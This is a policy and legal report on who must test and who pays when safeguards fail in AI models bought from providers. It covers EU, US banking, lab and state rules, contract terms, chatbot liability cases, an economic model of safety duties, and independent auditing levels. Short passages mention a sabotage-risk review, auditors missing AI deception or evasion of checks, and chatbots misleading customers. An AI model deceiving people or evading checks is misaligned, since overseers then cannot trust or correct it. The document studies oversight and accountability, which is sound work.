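The threshold was designed to allocate paperwork, and it doesn't measure whether a model is still safe after fine-tuning. Seth and colleagues used 8,000 consultations, the same number as in this example, for the clinical assistant whose refusals fell sharply. If a company's product is high-risk, the company has to test for such losses regardless of the threshold, as the system's provider. Fine-tuning an existing high-risk system may also count as a substantial modification.

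### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The duties on model providers have applied since August 2, 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards and national authorities that companies needed weren't ready. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

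The Omnibus also allows the Commission to limit some of these duties, including testing, where product law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission has until August 2027 to say which products this covers. Medical devices could be included, and their manufacturers must already show safety and performance under the EU's medical device rules, regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

An assistant already on the market when the AI Act's high-risk rules start generally does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. It would be hard to decide whether that has happened when the assistant's own code stays the same but the provider puts a new model behind the alias it uses. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (June 2026) reported that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modifications and on responsibilities along the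 supply chain.

### How bank supervisors treat a vendor's model

Banks also buy models to score credit applicants or detect fraud, and American supervisors have issued guidance on such models since at least 1997. The best-known guidance, SR 11-7 (2011), told banks to obtain test results from vendors, validate their own use of a product, and plan for a vendor's model becoming unavailable. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) replaced it on April 17, 2026.

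The current text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the central idea. A vendor may withhold its code, data or methods, but "the principles of model risk management remain applicable". Sound practice is for the bank to:

- understand the model's design, development data and performance;
- have the product validated, by its own staff or by outsiders, generally before first use;
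- keep comparing the model's output with what actually happened;
- document and evaluate any changes made to fit the bank's business.

Under the guidance, a bank that urgently needs a model before validation is finished can limit the model's use or watch it more closely. Similar models at two banks may present different risks, according to the guidance, and this is the basic reason for each bank to do its own check.

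This describes re-verification better than anything in the AI Act does, but it has little legal force. The OCC, which regulates national banks, says in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm, lists "streamlined expectations" for vendor models among the changes from the 2011 guidance.

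The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It covers a credit score that a large bank buys from a vendor, but not the chatbot that explains the score to a customer. Supervisors still expect a bank's general risk management to cover such tools, and they can act against unsafe practices. In April, they said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

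A bank can compare a credit model's output with real outcomes because it eventually learns which borrowers defaulted. The same check would be hard to do on a chatbot, because the bank seldom learns what followed from the chatbot's answers.

### Local validation in medicine

American medicine has a binding rule that buyers check a manufacturer's claims, but it applies to laboratory tests. Under section 493.1253 of the federal laboratory regulations, a laboratory that introduces an approved test system must show that it can match the manufacturer's figures for accuracy, precision and the range of results the test can report. It must do this before reporting any patient's result, and must also confirm that the manufacturer's normal values suit its patients. A laboratory that modifies the test must establish the performance figures itself.

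That last distinction would make sense for AI. A clinic that uses a product exactly as supplied would confirm the maker's figures on its own patients, but would have to produce new figures if it added instructions, documents or fine-tuning.

Hospitals that buy AI software have no equally general duty to check it. The Food and Drug Administration regulates AI medical devices mainly through their manufacturers. Hospitals could therefore lawfully adopt Epic's sepsis model without the kind of check that Michigan's researchers later made, whereas a hospital laboratory could not have introduced a new blood test without checking it first. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance on AI tools. It encourages hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool and to keep monitoring it after purchase.

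### What the state frontier laws give a deployer

AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois place duties on large developers of the most capable models, not on the companies that build with them. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect at the start of 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act*, an article from The Paypers (November 2026), the New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for incident reports. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028, the first state to do so, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

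Deployers can rely on the published documents to some extent, but mostly for information about catastrophic risks. SB 53 covers single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it has to summarise its assessment of these risks and say how far outside evaluators were involved. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about the risks or about whether it follows its own framework.

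This division of labour is partly useful to the clinic. The clinic can't test whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon, but it now has a statement on that risk for which the developer is legally accountable. It has no comparable assurance about how the model handles dizziness, overdoses or Tamil. It also might not hear about a problem quickly, because California's incident reports go to the state and not to the developer's customers.

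### Duties to obtain documents, to test and to monitor

| Who | Obtain documents | Test | Monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company building an ordinary AI system in the EU | Model provider must offer the Annex XII minimum, with an open-source exemption | No general duty | No general duty, but must report known risks |
| Maker of a high-risk system in the EU, from 2027 or 2028 | Written agreements with suppliers | Whole system, before launch, against preset thresholds | Throughout the system's life |
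| Deployer of a high-risk system in the EU, from 2027 or 2028 | Maker's instructions for use | No general duty | Follow instructions, keep logs, suspend and report |
| Large US bank with a vendor's statistical model (guidance only) | Design, data and performance | Usually before first use | Compare output with real outcomes |
| US laboratory with an approved test | Manufacturer's specifications | Before reporting any result | Regular quality control |
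| Customer of a frontier developer under the state laws | Published framework and risk summaries | None | None |

In the EU and in American laboratories, whoever assembles or alters a product has a heavier testing duty than a company that only uses it. A clinic that writes its own instructions for an AI assistant and adds its own leaflets should expect regulators to see it as an assembler. If the assistant sorts patients by urgency, the clinic would be wise to start keeping test records before 2027, since the provider's system card won't include them.

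## Who pays when an upstream safeguard fails?

If a provider's filter fails inside the clinic's assistant and a patient is harmed, she will probably seek compensation from the clinic first. Under the providers' standard contracts, the clinic can recover very little of what it pays her. She can sometimes sue the provider too, and new European Union rules make that easier from December 9, 2026.

### What providers promise in their contracts

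Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* offers its models "as is", with no warranty that their answers are accurate or complete. The customer has to evaluate whether the answers suit its purpose, including whether a person should review them. The terms cap Anthropic's liability for a customer's losses at the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, even if Anthropic was negligent, so a clinic that spends $150 a month could recover at most $1,800. Anthropic also accepts no liability for the consequences of suspending its service. On these terms, a clinic that lost its assistant when Fable 5 became unavailable in June 2026 would have had no claim for the disruption.

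OpenAI sets the same 12-month limit, though it does not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI also warrants, in the May 2025 version of its services agreement, that its services will "conform in all material respects with the Documentation". Only 17% of AI contracts include such a warranty, according to figures from TermScout and Stanford's CodeX centre reproduced on stateofai.pages.dev. If OpenAI stated in its documentation that a filter blocked something and the clinic's tests showed that it didn't, the clinic could claim a breach. It would first have to settle whether a figure in a system card counts as documentation, and the 12-month limit would still apply.

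The table compares the main terms. The Google column combines the company's Gemini API terms with ConductAtlas's automated summaries of the Google Cloud contract.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warranty of quality | None | Service matches its documentation | None |
| Limit on the provider's liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees, with exceptions | Based on 12 months' fees |
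| Responsibility for using outputs | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Claims the provider covers for the customer | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| Claims the customer covers for the provider | Those about its inputs or about banned uses | Any about its application, its content or a breach | Those about its applications, its data or banned uses |

The last row could cost a deployer more than the liability limit does. If a patient sues OpenAI over something the clinic's assistant told her, the clinic has agreed to pay OpenAI's legal costs and any damages, because the claim relates to the clinic's application. The clinic owes this even if it broke no rule, and the 12-month limit does not apply here. OpenAI kept both the limit and its own narrow indemnity for intellectual property in the January 2026 version of the agreement, according to ConductAtlas's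 record.

Some providers' terms could rule out the clinic's product before anyone tests it. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) forbids use "in clinical practice, to provide medical advice", and in anything that needs approval as a medical device. The ban was still in the version dated March 23, 2026, according to ConductAtlas. An assistant that only moves appointments might be acceptable, but one that discusses symptoms probably isn't. OpenAI says in its *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, that it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating health conditions, and it leaves customers to comply with health-care law.

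Providers' terms have improved slightly since 2023, when the Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* reviewed those of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI. All five companies supplied their models "as is", disclaimed every warranty and excluded most kinds of damages. Most capped their liability for the remaining damages at $200 or less, or at the price paid. At the time, Anthropic also required API customers to cover it against essentially any claim related to their access, even if they had followed its terms, but its current requirement is narrower.

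The institute was responding to people who wanted the AI Act, then under negotiation, to regulate only the companies at the end of the supply chain. They expected those companies to demand safety guarantees from their suppliers. The institute replied that most of these companies were small and could not change a large developer's terms. Three years later, none of the standard terms in the table includes a guarantee about refusals or filters, which supports the institute's prediction. A large customer may be able to negotiate one privately.

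### Indemnities that depend on filters and tests

An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's legal costs and damages. The intellectual-property indemnities in the table would help if, for example, a publisher sued the clinic because its assistant had reproduced a copyrighted article. But a customer can lose this protection by using the product carelessly.

OpenAI's indemnity for outputs does not apply if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use" any relevant citation, filtering or safety feature, or if the customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. Google's clause, which appears in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*, removes the indemnity when a customer "disregards, disables, or circumvents" the filters and other tools Google provides for responsible use.

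Google's choice of verbs is ambiguous for developers who leave the adjustable filters on recent Gemini models at their default setting, which is off. These developers have not disabled anything, but Google could argue that they have disregarded the filters. Developers can avoid that argument by setting a threshold for each category in their code. Google Cloud also limits its Vertex AI cover to "generally available versions" of Gemini and its other listed models, which excludes previews.

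Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft in effect pays for certain failures if the customer has done its own check. For companies building on the Azure OpenAI service, the published conditions have included keeping certain filters on, instructing the model not to infringe copyright, and testing the product for copied material. The customer must fix significant problems that the tests reveal, keep the report, and give it to Microsoft if somebody makes a claim.

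None of these indemnities covers injuries, though one that did would be valuable to the clinic. Even for copyright, the clinic may have less protection than it thinks. OpenAI excludes any output that the customer combines with another company's products or services. Read literally, that could exclude most applications, including one that combines a model with a booking system. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower, applying only to the extent that the claim arises from the combination.

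### Can a company blame its chatbot?

A patient has not signed the provider's contract, so her claim depends on the general law. Two companies have tried to avoid responsibility by arguing that their chatbot was a separate party.

The first case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, decided in February 2024 by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that a passenger could book at the normal price and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused to pay because its real policy, given on another page of the website, did not allow applications after travel.

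Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Schneier and Sanders, 2026, *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*). The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and a company is responsible for everything on its website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

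The second case is closer to the clinic's situation. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a German company, Aesthetify, run by two doctors. Its website's chatbot allegedly told visitors that the doctors were specialists in aesthetic medicine, or in plastic and aesthetic surgery, which was false. A consumer organisation sued under Germany's law against misleading commercial practices.

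The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered an end to the false claims. It rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and held the two doctors responsible regardless of the data used to train or ground it. A deployer in the same position could not defend itself by showing that the error came from its provider's training data. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the question was new, and the case was still on appeal when DLA Piper described it in June 2026.

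Air Canada lost because it had been careless, and the German case was about stopping misleading advertising, for which the consumer organisation did not have to prove fault. The two cases therefore don't fully support DLA Piper's suggestion that courts may be moving towards "effectively holding companies strictly liable" for what their chatbots say on their websites. Neither case involved an injury, and neither decided whether the company could recover its losses from the chatbot's supplier.

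Warning users to check the answers may not be enough either. In June 2026 another German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and, as Schneier and Sanders report, rejected the defence that users could check for themselves. Anthropic's contract requires the clinic to give its patients such a warning, but after this ruling the warning may not protect the clinic in a German court. The clinic's situation is different, though, because Google was publishing its own model's summaries.

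### California's AB 316

California addressed part of this question in AB 316, enacted in 2025. If someone sues a company that "developed, modified, or used" an AI system, claiming that the system caused harm, the company may not defend itself by saying that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The wording covers both the provider and the clinic.

A defendant such as the clinic can still present evidence that the patient would have been harmed anyway (causation), that nobody could have foreseen the failure (foreseeability), or that somebody else was mostly to blame (comparative fault). The clinic also still seems free to argue that the provider's filter failed, because that blames another company rather than the AI itself.

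AB 316 therefore removes an excuse but doesn't decide who pays. Courts must still work out how much care a deployer owes, whether that care includes testing the provider's filter, and how to divide the damages. The foreseeability argument will often depend on what the clinic had read and tested. If the provider's system card warned that the model handled indirect mentions of self-harm badly, the clinic would struggle to argue that such a failure was unforeseeable.

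According to DLA Piper, no American court appeared to have decided a case like Moffatt's or the German doctors' by June 2026. The closest disputes were about claims that chatbots had practised medicine or law without a licence.

### Reaching the provider through American law

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known attempt to hold a company further up the supply chain liable. A Florida mother sued both Character.AI's maker and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to the app's chatbots, killed himself.

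In May 2025 a federal court in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* (2026), an article by the lawyer Lena Kempe, explains that the court treated Character.AI as a product and not a service. This opens the way to strict product liability, under which an injured person has to prove a defect but not carelessness. The court also allowed two theories against Google:

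- **Component maker.** A company that supplies a part can be liable if the part is itself defective, or if the company took a substantial part in building it into a product that turned out to be dangerous.
- **Aiding and abetting.** A company can be liable for giving substantial assistance to somebody else's wrongdoing. The allegation was that Google supplied cloud infrastructure and specialised chips that Character.AI could not run without, which went beyond ordinary business services.

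The ruling is weaker support than it looks, because at that stage a judge decides only whether the claims could succeed if everything alleged were true. The parties settled before trial, so no appeal court has considered either theory in this case.

The component theory fits a model provider quite well, since a language model is more obviously part of a chatbot than a chip in a data centre is. Aiding and abetting fits less well when a provider sells the same API to thousands of customers and knows little about any one of them. A provider could also make a good case against the component claim by saying that the model behaved as documented and that the clinic's instructions, leaflets or missing emergency rule made the product dangerous. To answer this, the patient or the clinic would need evidence of how the model and its filter behaved separately from the rest of the application.

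Kempe advises providers to rewrite their contracts. She suggests they could ban high-risk uses such as mental health, and require deployers to cover lawsuits that arise from those uses or from changes to the model. If providers follow this advice, an injured person might win a lawsuit against the provider, but the deployer could still end up paying. OpenAI's agreement already works this way.

### The EU Product Liability Directive

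European law is about to give injured people a clearer route to the provider. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 8, 2026. (The original text said December 9, as many guides still do, but the EU corrected it in May.) Each member state must write the rules into its own law. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, but Gibson Dunn's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update after the start date may bring an older product under the new rules.

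Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person does not have to prove that anybody was careless. A separate proposal would have made it easier to prove fault in AI cases, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault, as Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD* explains.

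Compensation covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy, according to Gibson Dunn. Somebody in Moffatt's position would get nothing under this directive, but a patient who waited too long for treatment might receive compensation.

The directive counts software as a product, and counts intangible items and digital services as components if a product needs them to work. A rented model seems to qualify as a component. A clinic that has an assistant built and offers it under its own name counts as the manufacturer, and is liable for defects in the components it chose to build in. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the whole product defective. If that maker is outside the EU, the patient can also claim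 against its importer or its authorised representative in the EU.

Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt from the EU's new product liability rules. Michot and Kristensen (2026), in *The New EU Product Liability Reform*, note that a company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for the software's defects. A deployer that uses a volunteer project's filter may therefore be the only company the patient can sue.

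A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It can't use this defence when the defect comes from something within its control, either a software update or the lack of a necessary safety update. A provider controls its own filter, so it would usually be responsible for an update that weakened it, including an unannounced one.

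The clinic's position is less clear. A manufacturer's control includes another company's updates if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" them. A clinic that uses an alias has arguably consented to whatever model the provider puts behind that name. It has a better argument that the change was outside its control if it pinned a version and got a different model, as happened to Gemini customers in May 2025.

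**Presumptions of defect.** The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. Since she can't see inside the system, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence once she has shown that her claim is plausible. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose that evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, which could include the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems; or
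- the damage came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary or foreseeable use.

Another presumption, likely to matter most for AI, applies when technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove. The patient then need only show that the defect or effect is likely. The defendant can rebut each of these presumptions with evidence.

**Joint liability and recourse.** When several companies are liable for the same damage, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. Another company's role in the damage does not reduce a company's liability to her, and no contract can limit it. The company that pays can then seek a contribution from the others under national law (recourse).

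The rules cover the effect of contracts on recourse in much less detail. A manufacturer loses its recourse against the maker of a defective software component if that maker was a small company when it marketed the component and the contract waived recourse. The rule doesn't cover contracts with large companies. This could mean that large providers can't rely on such waivers, or that national contract law decides, in which case a 12-month limit might hold. This question could cost the clinic more than any other the directive leaves open.

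### One missed message

Suppose the provider updates its self-harm filter on a Thursday. On Saturday night, a patient writes to the clinic's assistant that she has taken the whole packet. The old filter would have caught the message, but the new one lets it through. The clinic's fixed rule misses it too, because it searches only for "overdose", and the model offers her an appointment on Tuesday. She waits, becomes seriously ill, and loses $200,000 in wages and medical costs.

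The clinic's contract gives it little protection. If it pays $150 a month, it can recover at most $1,800 from Anthropic. The same limit applies to OpenAI unless the clinic proves gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If it used the Gemini API, Google will probably reply that clinical use was forbidden. If the patient also sues the provider, OpenAI can ask the clinic to cover the claim. Anthropic's right to do so is narrower, but it covers claims related to users' inputs, which include the patient's message.

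In California, the patient would probably sue the clinic for negligence. AB 316 prevents the clinic from blaming the assistant, but the clinic could still blame the provider. The clinic's best evidence would be a regression test that passed on Wednesday and failed after the update. The patient's lawyers would ask why the clinic relied on a single keyword. She could also sue the provider as a component maker, and the $1,800 limit would not bind her because she never agreed to it. But that claim would rely on a theory that no appeal court accepted in Garcia.

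In the EU, the patient would not need to prove negligence if the clinic launched the assistant under its own name after December 8. With the same figures in euros, she could claim the full €200,000 from the clinic as manufacturer, or from the provider if the changed filter was defective and made the assistant defective. The directive lists the failure of a product "whose very purpose is to prevent damage" as relevant to whether it is defective, and a filter fits that description well. The provider could defend itself by proving that the defect came from the clinic's design, such as its narrow keyword rule or its instructions about appointments.

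If the patient sues the clinic, the clinic's final loss depends on how much it can recover from the provider through recourse. Suppose a national court considers the provider 60% responsible. The clinic could recover €120,000 if the contractual limit does not apply to recourse, but only €1,800 if it does, leaving it to pay €198,200. If a software company had built the assistant and sold it under its own name, that company would be the manufacturer, and the clinic's liability would mostly depend on national rules about medical care.

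Either way, the clinic should find out in advance whether its insurance would pay. Bird & Bird advise companies to check their policies for AI-related exclusions and gaps.

### Does testing protect a deployer or expose it?

A lawyer might worry that the clinic's test records could be used against it. Suppose the clinic had run 7,750 cases before launch, found three failures and gone ahead because three was within its limit. If one of those failures involved a patient who had "taken the whole packet", her lawyers would use the records to show the court that the clinic knew about the danger. In American courts, proof that a company knew of a serious danger and carried on can also support punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the patient for her loss.

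European rules can make such records a greater legal risk for the clinic. A court can order the clinic to hand them over and must presume a defect if the clinic refuses. Liability doesn't depend on fault, so the clinic can't avoid it by showing how carefully it tested. The clinic has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although Bird & Bird note that the availability of this defence depends on the member state. A report of a test that found the defect would defeat this defence, and a company that never tested would have no such report to disclose.

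Contracts can also penalise a customer for knowing about a problem. OpenAI's copyright indemnity does not apply if the customer knew that an output was likely to infringe, so a customer whose test reveals copying could lose the indemnity unless it fixes the problem.

But ignorance protects a deployer less than this argument assumes. OpenAI's exclusion also applies to a customer that "should have known". The European defence applies only if the state of knowledge allowed no one to discover the defect, so a clinic can't rely on it just because it didn't look. In a negligence case, a court can likewise ask what a reasonable clinic would have found. Air Canada lost even though there was no evidence that it had known about the wrong answer. If a system is high-risk under the AI Act, a court could presume a defect on the basis of missing tests alone.

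Testing also gives the clinic evidence it can't produce after a failure. Kempe calls recorded test results "a crucial defense", and DLA Piper draws a similar lesson about testing and monitoring from the Hamm case. In a negligence case, the clinic can use the records to show that it took reasonable care. Under the European directive, they can help rebut a presumption of defect. They can also show that the failure began with the provider's update, which the clinic needs to prove if it wants the provider to contribute. The provider will have its own records of the update, but it has little reason to volunteer them.

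On balance, testing protects a deployer that acts on the results. The greatest legal danger comes from finding a serious failure and doing nothing about it, which a company can avoid without giving up testing. If the clinic finds that its assistant offers an appointment to a patient who has taken a whole packet, it should fix the problem before launch, even if three failures are within its limit. It should then record the model version, the answer, the change and the result of the repeat test. For minor failures it accepts, it should record why it considered the remaining risk reasonable and who decided.

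## Could one trusted party check on everyone's behalf?

Thousands of companies build on the same few models, and many of them would be testing the same filters. If one competent party tested each model thoroughly and published the results, those companies could perhaps rely on them instead. The provider is the obvious candidate, and an independent auditor is the main alternative. Either could do part of the testing, but neither has the clinic's leaflets, instructions or patients' messages.

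### The case for relying on the provider

The provider can learn far more about its model than any customer can. It can switch off the filters, compare several versions from training and pay specialists to attack the system for weeks, while the clinic has a member of staff with a list of test messages. A small amateur test may even do harm if a few hundred good answers persuade the clinic that rare failures don't exist.

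Leaving the testing to the provider would also avoid a lot of repetition. If 10,000 deployers each spent 25 hours grading 3,000 answers, the total would be 250,000 hours, or about 125 working years, much of it spent on the same model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that shared assessments by independent experts would spare companies from evaluating the most advanced systems on their own, which would most help those with little safety expertise. A deployer could also point to such an assessment if a court or an insurer asked whether it had taken reasonable care.

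Small firms have the strongest case for not re-checking a provider's safety claims themselves. A practice with two doctors can't employ a testing team, and if everyone expected it to have one, it would probably drop its AI assistant or test it badly. Clinics already rely on suppliers for the sterility of their syringes instead of testing it themselves.

The provider's access and skill help it test the model, but not the clinic's application, where added documents or fine-tuning can change what the model refuses. The provider also has a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside AI companies to narrow their work or approve a release early so the company meets its deadlines.

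Having many companies check the same model is wasteful only if they all run the same tests. Suppose a model answers one in 10,000 patient messages dangerously. A clinic that tries 300 messages has a 3% chance of seeing a dangerous answer. If 100 clinics each try 300 different messages, the chance that at least one clinic sees a dangerous answer is 95%, but the others benefit only if that clinic tells them. Other hospitals could learn from Michigan's published check of Epic's sepsis model, but each still had to find its own alert setting.

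The point about small firms is harder to answer, because a small clinic can't rule out rare failures or hire skilled attackers. But the clinic's lack of money doesn't make the provider's claims more reliable. It is a reason for someone independent to test the model, or for clinics to share a set of test messages. Most firms can also test a few dozen cases themselves, which is enough to find the worst problems. Clinics can use syringes without testing them because outsiders inspect the manufacturers and a syringe works the same way in every clinic.

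### How a rule for deployers alone can lower safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how making deployers alone responsible for a minimum level of safety could make products less safe. Legislators might choose such a rule because they believe deployers know their applications best. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares it to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but places no requirements on their suppliers. The suppliers might then relax their own quality controls, since restaurants have to inspect the food anyway.

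In the simplest version of the model, safety is a single number. The provider goes first and brings the technology to a safety level β₀. The deployer then raises it to β₁, the safety of the finished product. Each unit of final safety brings in revenue r, of which the provider receives a share δ. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds:

provider's profit = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

deployer's profit = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

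Suppose revenue is 4 per unit of safety, the firms split it equally, and both cost coefficients, c₀ and c₁, are 1. The provider then earns 2β₁ − β₀², and the deployer earns 2β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)².

The deployer moves last, so we work out its choice first. Each extra unit of safety earns it 2. Adding an amount x costs x², so adding slightly more costs 2x per unit. The deployer stops at x = 1, where that cost equals the 2 it earns, however much the provider has contributed. The provider faces the same trade-off and also adds 1. The product's safety is 2, and each firm earns 2 × 2 − 1 = 3.

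Suppose the law requires the deployer to bring safety to at least 1.8. If the provider contributes nothing, the deployer has to supply all 1.8 itself. Its profit is then 2 × 1.8 − 1.8² = 0.36, which is still better than leaving the market with nothing. The provider earns 2 × 1.8 = 3.6 without spending anything, more than the 3 it earned before, so it stops contributing. Safety falls from 2 to 1.8, even though the deployer now spends 3.24 on it instead of 1.

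The paper's equations give these results for several possible rules:

| Minimum safety | Provider adds | Deployer adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | Deployer's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.8 for the deployer alone | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.36 |
| 2.4 for the deployer alone | 0.21 | 2.19 | 2.4 | 4.76 | 0 |
| 1.2 for the provider alone | 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 2.96 | 3.4 |
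| 1.2 for the provider, 2.4 for the product | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

A strict rule for the deployer alone raises safety, but the provider takes all the profit because it contributes only enough to keep the deployer in business. If the rule instead sets a minimum for each firm, safety rises just as much and both firms earn more than they would without a rule.

Both firms gain at those levels, but they would have difficulty agreeing on them without a law, because each firm pays the full cost of its own effort and receives only half the revenue from it. If the provider added 1.2 on trust, the deployer would go back to adding 1, because it would then earn 3.4 instead of 3.36. The provider would be left with 2.96, less than it started with, so it wouldn't add 1.2 in the first place. A legal minimum for both firms solves this by making their promises binding.

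Only some rules for deployers backfire. In this example, a minimum below 1.5 has no effect, because a provider that contributed nothing would earn twice the minimum, which is less than the 3 it already has. Minimums between 1.5 and 2 reduce safety, and those just above 1.5 reduce it most.

The result also concerns legal duties, so it doesn't mean that a clinic's voluntary tests will make its provider careless. Without a rule, the deployer in the model adds 1 to the product's safety whatever the provider does. If the provider stopped contributing, the product's safety would fall to 1 and the provider's profit would fall to 2.

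### How far the model applies

The example splits the revenue equally under every rule, but a real deployer whose profit fell from 3 to 0.36 would ask for better terms. Laufer and colleagues therefore let the firms negotiate the split after hearing the rule. They simulated 49,686 games with three ways of bargaining, and some rules still lowered safety under all three. These simulations used a fuller version of the model, in which firms also invest in performance. For the simple version, Laufer and colleagues prove that some minimum for the deployer lowers safety whenever both firms get a share of the revenue, though the range of harmful minimums is narrower when the deployer's share is large.

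The model's main results cover only one provider and one deployer, and Laufer and colleagues leave competition between firms to future research. A real provider sells the same filter to thousands of customers, most of them under no safety rule, so it would probably gain less by weakening the filter. The model also leaves out lawsuits and assumes that customers can see how safe a product is and pay in proportion. The deployer in the model can replace the provider's effort with its own, one unit for another, but a clinic that rents a closed AI model can't retrain it to make up for the provider's poor work.

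The model's biggest omission for this topic is uncertainty. Its deployer always knows exactly how much safety the provider has supplied, so it never has anything to check. Laufer also writes that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law. The EU's AI Act, for example, already puts some duties on providers as well as deployers. The model is still a useful warning against requiring deployers to test more while asking nothing more of providers.

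### What independent auditors could check

A minimum standard for providers is weak unless an outsider can confirm they meet it. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose "frontier AI auditing", in which independent experts with access to confidential information verify a developer's safety claims and compare its practices with agreed standards. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence or help with self-harm. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally.

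The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. The dates and costs are rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment.

| Level | Time and access | Cost | Feasible | What the auditor could still miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months, with API access and some internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Now | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
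| AAL-2 | Months, with some access to the model's internals, records and staff | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years, with full access and constant monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| AAL-4 | Continuous, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 | Entirely new ways to evade checks |

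These sums are small when split among many customers. If 10,000 deployers shared a $600,000 audit, each would pay $60, and the auditor would have access that none of them could get alone.

The clinic would still learn only part of what it needs to know. In Brundage and colleagues' example of a conclusion at the lowest level, the auditor finds no evidence, in a three-week evaluation through the API, that the system could reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The clinic couldn't have established that itself, but it also needs to know what the assistant tells a patient who has taken too many tablets. The proposal doesn't cover companies that only deploy or integrate somebody else's system. Brundage and colleagues call for separate assessments in high-risk settings, and add that an audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying model.

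An audit can also go out of date when the provider changes a filter or a routing rule, which Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift. From the second level upwards, auditors would confirm that they had examined the models and systems actually in use, which attestation might eventually make easier. At every level, the findings should list the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions change.

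### The audits that exist so far

Auditing of this kind did not exist in December 2025, when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field. Most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users and seldom retested a system after an update. AI companies decided whether to take part. The closest thing to an audit came from METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, which reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first audits at the lowest level.

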